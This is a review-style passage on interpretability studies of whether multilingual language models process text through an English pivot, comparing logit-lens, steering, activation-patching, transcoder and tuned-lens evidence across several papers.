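In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the decoded hidden states. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B.

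Aya was trained on the most languages and showed the least English. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may also rely more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and showed less English.

Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya. This may be because a French article depends on the gender of its noun, and English nouns have no grammatical gender. The researchers also couldn't classify words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch.

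Schut and colleagues next tested whether steering vectors built from English sentences could change what the models wrote. To get a vector for a topic such as animals, they subtracted the hidden states for other sentences from those for sentences about animals. They then added a multiple of this vector to the hidden states while the model was writing, and counted a success if the output contained the target word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the representation space is not universal, because if it were, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

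This conclusion doesn't follow, because a steering vector is only an estimate from a limited number of sentences. If a model processes English more reliably than Dutch, English sentences could give a less noisy estimate of a language-neutral direction. Researchers could test this by adding Dutch sentences until the Dutch estimate stops changing, then checking whether English still has an advantage.

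The steering vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, and part of the remaining difference came from the language itself. Schut and colleagues also mixed hidden states from English and Dutch versions of prompts such as "The capital of Canada is". Accuracy generally stayed between the models' scores in the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. Both results fit the idea that the models share concepts across languages and represent the language separately, although the models tended to answer in English.

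### Moving states between prompts

Activation patching can test whether a model separates concept from language, without relying on decoded words. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues used it in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (2024) and found evidence for language-neutral concepts. In one experiment in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), the researchers took a hidden state from a prompt for translating German into Italian, inserted it into a prompt for translating a different word from French into Chinese, and measured the probability of each concept in each language.

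If the model can express the inserted concept in Chinese, the concept is not tied to German or Italian. It could still be tied to English, because a model that converted every word into an English representation could pass that representation from one prompt to another just as easily.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to find out when a model's output language and content are each determined. They chose texts that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they copied states from prompts about different texts, which could supply a language but not the right content.

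In Gemma-3-4B, copying a state from a prompt that asked for English began to switch the output to English at about layer 16. At that layer, it made no difference whether the state came from the same text or a different one, but the content began to matter one layer later. In a reading test with four possible answers, copying a state from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a state from a different question stayed near chance.

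The table shows the layer at which each effect began in the three models tested. The last column is for closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk.

| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Related target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Llama's stages were less distinct, because its switch to English built up over several layers. The effect in the last column was weak. In Gemma, at most 12% of outputs switched from Nynorsk to Swedish.

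Qian and Scherrer's experiment shows that a signal to write English can take effect earlier than one to write Swedish, and that the English signal can be copied without the content. They interpret the early switch as a default English signal. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment does not show that the model passes through English when no prompt asks for it.

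Adding the average difference between the two kinds of hidden state switched most outputs to English. Changing selected autoencoder features for language left only 0–5% of outputs in English, the same as with no intervention, so an experiment using only autoencoder features would have missed the switch.

### Changing the training mix

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, models trained on other language mixes should give different results. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit lens to compare three models on word translation. Aya-23-8B was trained on a balanced mix of languages, while only about 8% of Llama 3.1-8B's training text was multilingual. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is Llama-2 with further training on Chinese.

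When translating from English to Chinese, Llama showed mainly English until the last layers. Aya showed several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Chinese-LLaMA showed mostly Chinese.

Trinley and colleagues added up each language's probability across the layers and compared the models over 54 translation tasks. Aya differed significantly from Llama for 8 of the 13 languages tracked. The presence of the target language affected the probabilities of 12 languages, compared with 7 for the source language.

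Even in Aya, English was the strongest language. The English-to-Chinese example can't explain why, because its prompt already contained English words. Chinese-LLaMA is a better test of whether another language can replace English, since it started from the same model family that Wendler and colleagues studied. But its developers also added 20,000 Chinese tokens to the vocabulary, so the lens had many more Chinese words among its possible outputs. The result may therefore reflect the new vocabulary as well as the new training text.

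*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports a similar shift towards Japanese. On an English question, the lens decoded mostly Japanese tokens from CAT-Thinking, a Japanese reasoning model, starting in the early layers. It also decoded many Chinese tokens from Qwen-3 and Swallow. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, not as proof of cause, but English does not dominate the decoded tokens in every model.

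### Models trained without English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, directly varied the mix of languages in the training text. They trained four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on web text, and four 4-layer models with about 69 million parameters on simple stories. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. They trained another 12-layer model on only those four languages, with 25% each. All the models used the same tokenizer design, with the tokenizer trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages.

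To trace computations in these models, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, the tool behind Anthropic's circuit for the opposite of "small". A sparse autoencoder describes the hidden state at one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder imitates what the feed-forward networks do in all layers. At layer ℓ, it reads the feed-forward network's input hₗ and computes feature strengths

zₗ = ReLU(Eₗ·hₗ + bₗ)

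Here Eₗ and bₗ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The features from all layers up to k together predict the output m of the feed-forward network in layer k:

mₖ ≈ D₁,ₖ·z₁ + D₂,ₖ·z₂ + … + Dₖ,ₖ·zₖ + cₖ

Each matrix D gives the effect of one layer's features on layer k, and c is a constant vector. Training makes the prediction accurate while keeping few features active. Because one feature can act directly on several later layers, researchers don't need to follow a chain of near-identical features from layer to layer. For a given prompt, they can treat the attention pattern as fixed, calculate how strongly each feature influences others, and draw the most important connections as an attribution graph.

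Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across the five languages. This is similar to the entropy score for neurons in the previous section. The score ranges from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score for every mix was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell again towards the output. Without English in the mix, the peak was in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space can form without English as a pivot.

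Their description of this space as an architectural property goes too far, because the 4-layer models did not show the pattern, and Blum and colleagues could make networks of the same design merge languages or keep them apart by changing the training text. Also, a feature that is active in several languages may not have the same effect in each.

The result without English does not rule out a bias towards English in the other models. Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between features specific to other languages and features specific to English rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew from 20% to 90%. These percentages are hard to interpret because such overlaps seem impossible under the definition used. A feature counts as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, so it could be specific to two languages only if exactly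 half of the sequences were in each.

Their interventions on the late layers gave clearer results. In those layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of a language's tokens. When the researchers switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the new language moved up the model's ranking. Getting exactly the right word usually took further changes.

### Why English still works better

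Models can share features across languages and still perform better in English, even when trained on equal amounts of text in each language. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how well text in each language activates the shared features and how well the model turns the result into words in that language.

Researchers asked the models for the opposite of "men" in several languages. In Arabic, the model trained on 90% English answered incorrectly and lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most other languages. The group appeared in the model trained on 50% English. Other features tended to copy "men" from the prompt, which made the right answer less likely. The 90% English model answered correctly when the researchers strengthened the missing group and weakened the copying features. They searched a wide range of strengths to find ones that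 worked, so the intervention shows that these features can produce the answer but is weaker evidence that their absence caused the error.

Tokenization also put Arabic at a disadvantage, even though the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language. It split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. About 89% of the Arabic fragments had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. The first layers then had to recombine the fragments into words, which left weaker connections from the Arabic tokens to the features that selected the answer.

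When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned models on Arabic, Chinese or German, features changed most in the late layers, which produce words in a particular language. Better performance in a language may therefore depend more on improving how the model converts text to and from the shared space than on a new representation of the content. The main experiments used small models, so this may not be the whole explanation for larger ones.

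### When the lens changes the answer

A tuned lens adds a trained step before decoding. For each layer n, it learns a matrix Mₙ and a vector bₙ, and computes

p = softmax(U·(Mₙ·hₙ + bₙ))

A tuned lens is trained to make its probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This can correct for differences between the coordinates of the middle and last layers, but it can also hide a pivot language. For example, if a middle-layer state represents "flower" in English and also contains the instruction to answer in Chinese, the trained step could combine the two and produce the Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues avoided tuned lenses for this reason.

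Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-TunedLens*, trained such a lens on ten Indian languages and English for the model Sarvam-1. On a Hindi exam question, a standard tuned lens developed for English gave predictions biased towards English tokens, while the new lens increasingly produced meaningful Hindi ones. In the first 15 or so layers, the logit lens's top token matched the model's final prediction less than 2% of the time for most Indian languages. The new lens's match rate was 11% for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati at layer 1, and 3% to 6% for Indian languages in the middle layers.

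The absolute figures need caution because agreement for the logit lens dropped sharply at the final layer, where the lens and the model perform the same calculation and should agree completely. The new lens was trained to match the final output, so the Hindi words show that a linear map can predict some of the model's later Hindi output from the middle layers, not that those layers represent the question in Hindi.

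Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens, a tuned lens and a mixture model on the same hidden states to test how much the choice of method matters. The mixture model, like the one Shani and Basirat used, assigns each state to the language whose distribution of states it fits best. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question.

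Each method's design affects its result. The logit lens favours words whose output vectors are close to the hidden state, and the tuned lens favours the final output. The mixture model learns from states produced by text in each language, so it can identify the input language even if the same direction represents the content in every language. When these methods give different results for the same model, it is because they measure different things.

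Differences between models tested with the same method are better evidence about the models themselves. In translation tasks between non-English languages, Bayazit and colleagues found that English words kept a relatively high probability in Llama-2-7B, a lower one in Aya-23-8B, and the lowest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. The results changed little with the subject of the questions or after instruction tuning, although the number of candidate languages affected the absolute values. Comparisons between models still need care when their vocabularies differ, as they did for Chinese-LLaMA.

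Wendler and colleagues disagree with Schut and colleagues partly over what should count as English. Both groups find English words in the middle layers and signs that languages share concepts. The evidence best supports a shared representation that lies closer to the dominant language in some models, though no current method measures the size of this bias independently of the vocabulary. The evidence does not establish that these models translate everything into English.
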